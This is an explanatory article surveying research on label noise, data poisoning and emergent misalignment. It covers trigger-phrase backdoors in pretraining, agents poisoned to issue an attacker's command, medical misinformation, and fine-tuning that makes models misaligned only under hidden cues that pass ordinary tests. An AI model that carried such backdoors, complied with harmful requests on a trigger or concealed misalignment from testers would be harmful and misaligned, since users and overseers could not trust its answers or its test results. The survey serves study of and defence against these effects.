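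Rolnick and colleagues attribute networks' tolerance of random label noise to the errors roughly cancelling out. But this works only if the correct label remains the most common one and there are enough correct examples. On MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Rolnick and colleagues held the number of correct examples fixed as they added noise, and found that losing correct examples did more damage than gaining wrong ones. A rare slice has few correct examples, so these results give little reason to expect a model to tolerate label noise there.

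Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, compared scattered and concentrated errors by changing 20% of MNIST's training labels in two ways. When the errors were scattered at random, the network still reached almost 100% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. To concentrate the errors, they grouped similar images of each digit into clusters, chose one cluster per digit and gave all its images the same wrong label. An annotator who labels every poodle as a cat would create this kind of error. With the concentrated errors, accuracy fell to about 80%.

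Their explanation is that a network tends to give a new image the most common label among the training images most similar to it. Scattered errors rarely outnumber the correct labels in any group of similar images. Concentrated errors outnumber them wherever they occur, so the model is wrong there and right elsewhere, and accuracy falls by about the share of the data that is mislabelled. Repeatedly replacing one label with the same wrong one isn't enough to cause this. When Drory and colleagues gave each digit a single wrong label but scattered the errors at random, the network stayed accurate until nearly half the labels were wrong.

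The 20-point drop is an extreme case, because MNIST is an easy dataset and every label in the chosen clusters was wrong. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) reports smaller differences on photographs. In theory, an ideal classifier with ten classes can tolerate up to 90% wrong labels if they are spread evenly over the classes, and up to 50% if each class is confused with only one other. Errors that depend on a record's features have no such safe range, and on artificial data the worst pattern of these errors lowered accuracy substantially with only 10% to 20% of labels wrong.

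On CIFAR-10, Oyen and colleagues tested several training methods for handling wrong labels. With 20% of labels wrong, one of the best methods, MixUp, scored 90.5% when errors depended only on the class and 89.9% when they depended on the image. With 40% wrong, the scores were 86.3% and 78.3%. The image-dependent errors were more likely for some images than for others, but they didn't dominate a whole cluster as the errors in the MNIST experiment did.

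A few wrong labels can make a model fail when they all fall in one recognisable group. In the mammography experiment by Stanley and colleagues, wrong labels on about 0.35% of the whole collection lowered sensitivity on Fujifilm images by 17 points. Errors spread over a random third of the images affected about 4.5% of the collection, roughly 13 times as many, but did almost no harm when the threshold was set using correct labels. A buyer who compared the two datasets by overall error rate would choose the one that produced the worse model for Fujifilm patients.

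### Why cleaning can remove the wrong records

A common way to clean a dataset is to train a first model on it and treat the records with the highest loss as suspect. But correct records of rare cases also have a high loss, because they too differ from the rest of the data. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled records and useful examples of rare groups as statistically indistinguishable during training. A filter that can't tell them apart will delete the rare cases along with the errors, for the same reason that a model in Feldman's account has to memorise both.

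Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet's training images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3, then retrained the model. A high score means that a model struggles to predict the image's label from the rest of the data. Accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number of images at random. Removing the mislabelled images among the high-scoring ones should have helped, if it had any effect, so the loss of useful rare images must have outweighed any benefit. However, the difference is under a point, and ImageNet's labels are mostly correct. The same filter might improve a model trained on a dataset with many more wrong labels.

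Some methods instead give high-loss records extra weight, on the theory that these are neglected rare cases. Jo and colleagues tested one such method, AFR, on the Waterbirds dataset. Its accuracy in the worst group fell from 88.3% with the original labels to 52.9% when they flipped 30% of the training labels at random, because AFR then gave extra weight to mislabelled records too.

They also tested KNN-RAD, which tries to correct each label using similar records before it retrains part of the model. With 30% of all labels flipped at random, its worst-group accuracy was 68.9%. They then flipped labels only in the two minority groups, waterbirds over land and landbirds over water, which together have 240 of the 4,795 training images. Worst-group accuracy was 88.1% with 10% of the labels in those groups wrong, and 7.5%, far below guessing, with 60% wrong. Flipping 60% of the minority labels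 made about 144 labels wrong, or 3% of the dataset, while the random flips made more than 1,400 wrong. Using similar records can't correct an error that most of those records share, and it may replace the remaining correct labels with wrong ones.

Training methods designed to withstand wrong labels can also protect a large group better than a small one. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) reports an experiment on a version of CIFAR-10 divided into two groups. The experiment measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. In the majority group, calibration held up until more than a quarter of the labels were wrong. In the minority group, which had 30% of the data, it worsened even at low error rates.

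Separating rare records from wrong ones takes information from outside the training set. Jo and colleagues' method compares each training image with a reference set whose labels and groups people have checked. A landbird over land with the label "waterbird" looks unlike the checked waterbirds over land, so the method gives it little weight, while it gives a real waterbird over land a lot. With 60% of the minority labels wrong, the method still reached 78.3% in the worst group. But the checked data available for Waterbirds includes 599 images from the two minority groups, more than twice as many as the training set, and few dataset owners will have that many checked examples of their rarest cases. Jo and colleagues also do not establish what happens when a group is missing from the reference set.

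## How little bad data is enough to change a language model?

A much smaller share of bad data than the 0.35% in the mammography experiment can change a language model. How much it takes depends on the behaviour and on whether we measure bad data by the number of bad examples (n) or by their share of the dataset (n/N). Adding a million clean documents lowers the share but leaves the number unchanged. More clean data therefore protects a model if what it learns depends on the share, but does little if it depends on the number.

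### A trigger phrase and 250 documents

To separate the two measures, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They followed a common rule of about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of training text per parameter, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. To create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase, they mixed each dataset with 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired the phrase with gibberish.

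They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the output was noticeably garbled. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work in any of them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The same number of documents was therefore enough even when their share of the training text was about 22 times smaller.

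Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text in their training data. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned examples also mattered most when model size was fixed. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. In another test, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Shares of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5% had similar effects once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned examples.

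These are all simple behaviours. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the gibberish backdoor as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

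### More harmful behaviours and larger models

A more harmful backdoor did survive those later stages in an experiment by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue an attacker's command. With 0.1% of the original text poisoned, the largest agent did so on 92.7% of test prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another. (They counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate per attempt was lower.)

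Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text. The backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at 0.1%. The exact numbers are unreliable because each comes from a single training run, and an intermediate amount of poison gave an even lower rate. Still, the backdoor was weak even with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. This suggests that the number of documents needed depends on what the model has to learn.

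The amount of bad data needed may also depend on the model. At the 0.1% dose, the stronger trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model and 51.9% in the middle one. This suggests that larger models are more vulnerable, but *ToxScreen* (2026) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and found no steady pattern with size. A backdoor that stopped models from refusing requests worked 72% to 82% of the time at 8 and 12 billion parameters but poorly at 4 billion or fewer. Another, which changed the sentiment of a model's answers, worked in several smaller models but failed at 7 and 70 billion. Therefore, 250 documents is not a safe minimum for other behaviours or models.

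Ordinary benchmark scores did not reveal the backdoor in the study by Hu and colleagues. After the first stage of training, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% with poisoned data and 58.3% without it.

### False medical text

Bad data can also change a model's answers without a trigger. Alber and colleagues tested this with medical misinformation in a January 2025 Nature Medicine study. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, according to NYU Langone, where the team works. NYU Langone and Carew's summary for JournalFeed both report that replacing 0.001% of the training data with false medical text significantly increased potentially harmful outputs, though a significant increase can still be small. The standard public benchmarks for medical models did not detect the poisoned models.

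The share of bad data is tiny because it is measured against text on every subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that genuine text about one treatment makes up 0.002% of a dataset. If someone adds false text about that treatment equal to 0.001% of the dataset, about a third of all the text on it is false. A model has little other text from which to learn about the treatment.

False statements are also more damaging when they are consistent with each other. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes experiments in which each problem appeared twice in the training data, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. Models tended to prefer the right answer when the errors had no common pattern, but showed no such preference in the main experiments where the errors followed a coherent false rule. Drory and colleagues found a similar difference between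 scattered and concentrated errors in their MNIST experiments.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false posts taken from Facebook about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models claimed that police had arrested people for arson, even when they did not repeat the posts' inflated number of arrests. In a separate task, false training data skewed models' decisions even when the models answered direct questions about the facts correctly.

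### Average quality depends on the share

The share matters more for how well a model predicts ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted. They compared perplexity on clean text and found that the damage approximately followed a power law:

Δ = (perplexity with bad data ÷ perplexity without it) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

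Here ε is the share of bad data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. In a simple theory, a equals 2. The best parameters for clean text are at a smooth minimum of the loss, so a small move away from them raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of the distance. Bad data moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, so the loss rises in proportion to ε². Cutting the share of bad data by a factor of 10 would then cut the damage by a factor of 100.

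The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to long-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the information. Their experiments used larger shares of bad data than the backdoor studies, so the formula may not hold at 0.00016%. If it does, a backdoor can work perfectly while the same documents barely lower average quality.

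### The first experiment on emergent misalignment

A backdoor gives a model one planned behaviour. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on bad examples of one narrow kind makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws.

The resulting model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the version published in Nature. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to coding about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some of these answers suggested that AI should enslave humans. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the misalignment did not appear when the team fine-tuned on secure code or presented the insecure code as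 educational.

Every answer in the fine-tuning set was bad, so this experiment can't show how small a share of bad answers would have the same effect. Even when all the examples are bad, a model may need thousands of them to change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, uses only fine-tuning datasets with at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak effect is less likely to be due to too little data.

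### Mixing good and bad examples

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest share of bad data that causes misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad ones, then scored its answers to 44 questions that might provoke misaligned behaviour. With subtly incorrect health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75% and was still mild.

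They also examined the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, so it appears to be part of the cause. In both the health and code mixtures, the feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, so the bad data had already changed the model while its misalignment score on the 44 questions was still 0%. This doesn't prove that a model with 5% bad data would harm anyone, but it makes 25% and 75% poor choices for a safety limit.

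In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) ran similar tests with 10% to 90% correct data in four fields. They also used GPT-4o and 6,000 training examples. The table gives their results for code, finance and law. The "evil rate" is the proportion of answers to general questions that another model rated as harmful. In each cell, the first figure is for obviously wrong training data and the second is for subtly wrong training data.

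| Incorrect training data | Poor or dangerous code answers | Evil rate, finance | Evil rate, law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 9.5% / 5.0% | 2.3% / 0% |
| 90% | 49% | 22.5% / 38.9% | 29.7% / 46.5% |

The paper is inconsistent about the effects of small shares of incorrect data. According to the results section, 10% to 25% incorrect data had "insignificant effects" on both performance and moral alignment, but according to the conclusion, even 10% caused a "dramatic drop" in performance and safety. The figures mostly support the results section. With 10% incorrect data, 3% of the code answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 4% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning, and the evil rate was zero in both finance and law.

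One decline does fit the conclusion. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave 89 "excellent" answers to 100 finance questions, while the model fine-tuned on data that was 10% obviously wrong gave 16. Nearly all its other answers were "good". But Ouyang and colleagues had no model fine-tuned entirely on correct data. The point labelled "100% correct" in their graphs is GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The decline could therefore come from fine-tuning itself, perhaps because the training answers were plainer than GPT-4o's usual answers.

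Ouyang and colleagues report evil rates for health that are identical to those for finance in every row. This looks like a copying error, so the health rates can't confirm the 25% threshold that Wang and colleagues found. For code, the evil rate was zero even with 90% incorrect data. Ouyang and colleagues tested only each model's most likely answer, which could miss harmful answers that appear some of the time.

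The type of good data may also matter. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, while Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations. Misalignment in the second study's GPT-4o models stayed below 0.4% on general questions in every mixture up to 90% insecure code, but was far higher on prompts that resembled the coding data.

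Low rates of misalignment are hard to interpret without a comparison. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, reports fine-tuning models on two harmless datasets about unusual preferences. A commonly used test classified 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers as emergently misaligned. An earlier study had found about 4% after training on insecure code. A buyer who sees a rate of 5% would need to compare it with the rate for a model fine-tuned on similar but correct data before blaming the bad examples.

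### Why one behaviour needs 250 documents and another needs 25%

The smallest amount of bad data that had an effect varied enormously across these experiments. Smaller amounts might also have an effect, since these are only the smallest that the researchers tried successfully.

| Study | Behaviour | Bad examples | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% |
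| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command after a trigger, on 1.4% of prompts | 2,500 | 0.0005% |
| Wang and colleagues | Broad misalignment from health advice | 1,500 | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Broad misalignment from insecure code | 4,500 | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Harmful general answers after finance training | 4,500 | 75% |

The two kinds of dose are less contradictory if the share is measured among similar examples. Call the bad examples that resemble a given prompt n_b and the good ones n_g. The local share is then

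s = n_b / (n_b + n_g)

A rare trigger phrase appears in almost no clean documents, so n_g is close to zero and s is close to 1 however large the dataset is. Adding clean text on other subjects doesn't change s. The model only needs enough bad examples to learn to associate the phrase with the bad output, and a few hundred were enough when that output was gibberish.

A general question resembles many more of the good examples. If 5% of the advice in a fine-tuning set is bad, then about 5% of the examples that resemble a typical request for advice are bad, and the good answers outweigh them. Changing the model's behavior broadly should therefore take a much larger share of bad data. Medical misinformation falls between the broad and narrow cases, because good text on the same subject exists but may be scarce.

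Retraining experiments give this explanation some support. Wang and colleagues made a model misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it further on secure code. About 120 secure examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. In Hu and colleagues' study, whole stages of clean training failed to remove the backdoor, presumably because few of the clean examples were related to the trigger. But good data can also hide a broad problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations still misbehaved when prompts resembled the code.

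Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested how good data affects misalignment tied to a cue. Three models trained on 1,247 harmful medical examples gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when the cue was present. Adding 423 good examples without the cue barely changed the rates, which were then 11.8% to 21.8%. That fits the explanation, but the test is weak because the share of bad data fell only from 100% to about 75%.

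For broad misalignment, it is still unclear whether the number of bad examples or their share of the data matters more. Wang and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both kept the total at 6,000 examples, so every increase in the share also increased the count. A buyer therefore can't tell from their results whether 1,500 bad health answers would still cause harm among 100,000 good ones. Bad examples also differ in strength, since 5% of a harmful dataset can sometimes have the same effect as the whole dataset. A clearer experiment would keep the same 1,500 bad answers and vary only the number of good ones, as Souly and colleagues did for backdoors.

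## Why can a model trained on a bad slice pass ordinary tests?

Good data can stop a model from misbehaving on general questions but leave it misbehaving on prompts that resemble the bad examples. Every training example pairs a prompt with an answer, so bad answers can make a model more likely to respond badly to all prompts, or only to those that share some feature with the bad examples, such as their subject or format. Dubiński and colleagues call the second outcome conditional misalignment. A test made up of general questions lacks the feature that triggers the bad answers.

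A simplified calculation shows why adding good data favours the second outcome. A language model's loss on an example is −ln of the probability it gave to the training answer. Suppose a share ε of the answers is harmful, and all the model has to predict is whether an answer will be harmful. If it ignores the prompt, its best guess is ε every time, and its average loss is

H(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

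If a cue marks every harmful example, a model can use it to cut this loss, H, to zero. H is 0.50 when 20% of the answers are harmful and 0.20 when 5% are, so learning the cue lowers the loss in both cases. When every answer is harmful, H is already zero and the cue can't reduce it.

### Poisonous fish recipes

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset in which the cue was the recipe's topic. They had a language model write fish and seafood recipes that each contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and safe recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the two in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

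The models were tested on sea-themed versions of eight general questions from earlier research on emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow bad training). After training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. It was 0% for the ordinary versions of all three. These questions were selected, so their rates don't give an average for the model. None of them asks for a recipe, so the bad behaviour had spread to other subjects, as in emergent misalignment, but only where something in the prompt suggested fish or the sea.

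The same model matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness. Models that are misaligned on all kinds of prompts tend to do worse on this test, so a buyer might have noticed the problem if the score had dropped.

The problem was easier to see in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes. The paper's main text reports a misalignment rate of zero on ordinary questions for every mixture, but the results in its appendix contradict this for GPT-4.1.

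The local share s from the previous section helps explain the pattern. Among the fish recipes, s was 100% in every mixture, however many safe recipes for other dishes the mixture contained. None of the mixtures included safe fish recipes, so we can't tell from the experiment how many it would take to remove the behaviour.

### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

In a second experiment, the cue was a format. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code from the first emergent misalignment experiment with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the original eight questions with and without a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message). The system prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, although the questions were not about programming.

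| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers in the code format by less than three percentage points. This could be because few of the good conversations looked like coding tasks, in which case insecure code would make up nearly 100% of the examples that did in both mixtures. Models trained on only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers in the code format. Thresholds measured with general questions, such as the 75% that Wang and colleagues found for insecure code, therefore don't show how much bad data is safe when a prompt contains the cue.

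Misalignment also rose without the exact wording of the system prompt, when the researchers embedded a question in the code of a web application. It rose more moderately when they mentioned that the user was a Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from another developer, showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained it on bad security advice instead of code, they could bring out the misalignment just by asking it to explain the answer to a complete beginner, a request few testers would suspect.

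The average misalignment rate in the code format rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rates for single questions did not. On a question that offered to grant the model any wish, misalignment could fall as the share of bad data rose. On other questions, misalignment did not appear until the share passed some threshold. To check that this wasn't noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the highest and lowest points did not overlap. They have no full explanation. A buyer who relied on one or two questions could conclude that the model with more bad training data was safer.

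### Repairing the model afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem may train the model further on good data. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that they had trained only on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 good conversations. After 10,000, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. In the code format, the rate was about ten times higher than on the standard questions, at 0.41%. The rate for GPT-4o without any fine-tuning was 0%. In one of the fine-tuned models, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions.

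The 0.41% rate is far below the 22.3% from the mixture with 20% insecure code, so good data may help more when it comes last. But some misalignment remained in DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 good conversations.

More misalignment remained in an experiment with more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite this 2025 experiment, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

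Another approach is to change the prompts in the bad examples so that the bad answers seem acceptable. This seemed to work for the educational version of the insecure code until Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with a classroom framing around each question. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational examples then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the rate for models trained on secure code stayed near zero. In GPT-4o, the rate for the educational examples was only 0.3%.

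Inoculation prompting is a related technique that Anthropic has used in training its Claude models. The developer gives the bad examples a system prompt that requests or excuses the behaviour, so that the model is less likely to repeat it without that prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a dataset that mixed 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in a distinctive format.

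Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. The researchers then added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data. Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time with the training prompt. Some also called themselves Hitler when the system prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which a tester could easily mistake for a safeguard.

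These results come from fine-tuning on fixed examples. Anthropic's use of inoculation prompting may be safer because its models learn from their own outputs and reason before they answer. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. That prompt later produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written-out reasoning in the training data also reduced the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1.

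### How much of the harm does dilution remove?

Saxena found that a model can tie bad behaviour to a cue without also training on good examples that lack the cue. The cue was an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. Without it, the three models trained only on harmful medical advice gave misaligned answers no more than 1.0% of the time, far below their rates with it. The loss calculation, which suggests that good examples without the cue are necessary, can't explain this result because H is zero when all the data is bad.

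Rewording the cue weakened the effect but didn't remove it. In one model, misalignment fell from 21.8% with the original instruction to between 10.0% and 11.2% with two paraphrases. The behaviour depended less on the cue in models trained on risky financial advice, which gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without it. Saxena suggests this is because ideas such as risk and investment come up in so many other subjects.

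How much dilution helps may depend on how sharply the cue separates bad examples from good ones. In one experiment, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) put a trigger, such as a meaningless tag, in the system prompt of each of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, and added general examples without the trigger. Misalignment disappeared on every prompt without the trigger but stayed the same or became slightly stronger on prompts with it, so the good data had hidden the problem without reducing it.

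*ContextLift* (2026) tested models trained on bad security, legal or medical advice, using a looser cue, a single sentence that mentions the field of the bad data. When the researchers added 20% general safety examples without diluting the bad advice, misalignment was 1.9% to 5.6% without the cue and 18.9% to 58.2% with it. When they also diluted the bad advice with harmless data, the rates with the cue fell to between 7.5% and 18.3%. Dilution therefore seems to have removed more than half of the misalignment that the cue could bring out. But in diluted models trained without the safety examples, the rate without the cue was already only about 2%, and a buyer who saw just that figure would think the problem was almost gone.

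### The goblins that spread

A habit that a model learns in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase didn't seem alarming until it grew with GPT-5.4.

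OpenAI then found that the mentions were concentrated in one slice of its traffic. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses.

The source was a reward signal rather than a batch of bad records. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

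The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions also rose without it, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a loop that could spread and strengthen the habit:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rated answers mention creatures.
3. The model mentions creatures more often in its new answers.
4. Developers use some of these answers as fine-tuning data.
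5. The model trains on them and picks up the habit more strongly.

The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and later removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

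The comparison of scores is good evidence that the reward favoured goblins. The evidence for the rest of the loop is weaker, because OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward or without the reused answers. The effect was harmless, and easy to notice because "goblin" is an odd word. A subtler habit, such as overconfidence in medical answers, could spread the same way without anyone noticing.

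A controlled experiment helps explain why some habits spread and others stay hidden. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small models on four habits, one of which was mentioning goblins. They taught each habit under 15 different system prompts and measured how narrowly it stayed with the prompt used in training:

Δ = (rate under the training prompt) − (average rate under other prompts)

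Habits tended to spread more widely to other prompts when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. When Zhao and colleagues trained one model to mention goblins under the common prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a difference of 16.6 points.

They then repeated the training but mixed in the original model's own answers to prompts without a special system prompt. The rate was 62.7% under the training prompt but only 4.0% under other prompts. The added data had almost stopped the behaviour from spreading to other prompts without weakening it under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues propose this as a way to contain unwanted behaviour, but if a developer doesn't know the behaviour exists, the same mixture can hide it from general tests.

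### Tests that resemble the suspect slice

An average over test prompts can hide a bad context just as an average over records can hide a bad slice. The GPT-4o models trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in the code format. If one test prompt in 100 asks for that format, they add only about 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. Nobody would notice that difference, because fine-tuning on harmless data can itself produce a measured rate of around 5% (see the previous section). But if a buyer's product puts every answer in a similar template, 22.3% is the better estimate of what its users would see.

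The simplest test is an ordinary request from the suspect slice, such as one for a fish recipe. *ContextLift* tested a remedy that adds safety examples in contexts taken from the training data. The treated models mostly stopped misbehaving when a prompt merely resembled the bad data, but they still gave misaligned answers to direct requests in the same field 93% to 99% of the time. A buyer should also ask unrelated questions with and without features of the slice, such as its subject, format or usual system prompt. Asking the model the same pairs of questions before fine-tuning would show whether the feature alone changes the answers.

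A suspect slice may contain no wrong records. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on appropriate advice about selecting farm animals by sex. Misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. On a standard test for emergent misalignment, the same models scored no higher than 1.8%. Checking every training record would have found nothing to remove, so tests also need to cover related situations where the same advice would be wrong.

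Bakman and colleagues found a similar problem with privacy after training models to recommend keeping and sharing research data. General safety examples did not reliably fix it, even when they outnumbered the fine-tuning examples four to one. Good examples from the affected field reduced the problem substantially, so the repair examples, like the test questions, had to come from that field.

All of these tests require some idea of what the cue might be. Dubiński and colleagues think a tester who hasn't seen the bad data is unlikely to guess it, and real cues can be obscure. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that one open model learned to reject true statements about inventions when they were written in a style found in its training data. A list of the data's sources, subjects and prompt formats would give a buyer somewhere to start, even if the seller won't release the records.

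## Can a harmful behaviour be traced to particular training examples?

When a test reveals a harmful behaviour, data attribution can estimate how much each training record contributed to it. This requires the training data and usually the model's parameters, so it is mostly useful to developers and to buyers who fine-tune a model themselves. Other buyers will hear about it when a seller says it has found and removed the records that caused a problem.

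### Remove, retrain and compare

Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores compare models trained with and without a record. The ideal test for attribution makes the same comparison for any behaviour:

effect of m = φ(trained on everything) − φ(trained without m)

Here φ (phi) is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the share of answers that are misaligned.

Testing each record in a fine-tuning set of 6,000 by removing it and retraining takes 6,001 training runs, including one on the full set. In practice it takes far more, because two runs on identical data produce slightly different models if the records come in a different order, and this difference can easily be larger than the effect of one record. The test can also miss a cause, because if two records teach the same thing, removing either one alone may change nothing. Researchers therefore estimate the effects from a single trained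 model, then retrain a few times to check the estimates.

### The influence formula

The best-known estimate comes from influence functions, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s. Instead of removing a record, they ask what would happen if it counted slightly more in the average loss. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the formula, which in shortened notation is

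dφ/dw_m = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_m

- w_m is the weight of record m, so dφ/dw_m is the rate at which the behaviour changes as that weight increases.
- ∇ℓ_m is the gradient of the loss on record m. It is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases.
- ∇φ is the same kind of list for the behaviour. The ᵀ means that we multiply it entry by entry with the list on its right and add up the results.
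- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around the trained parameters. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

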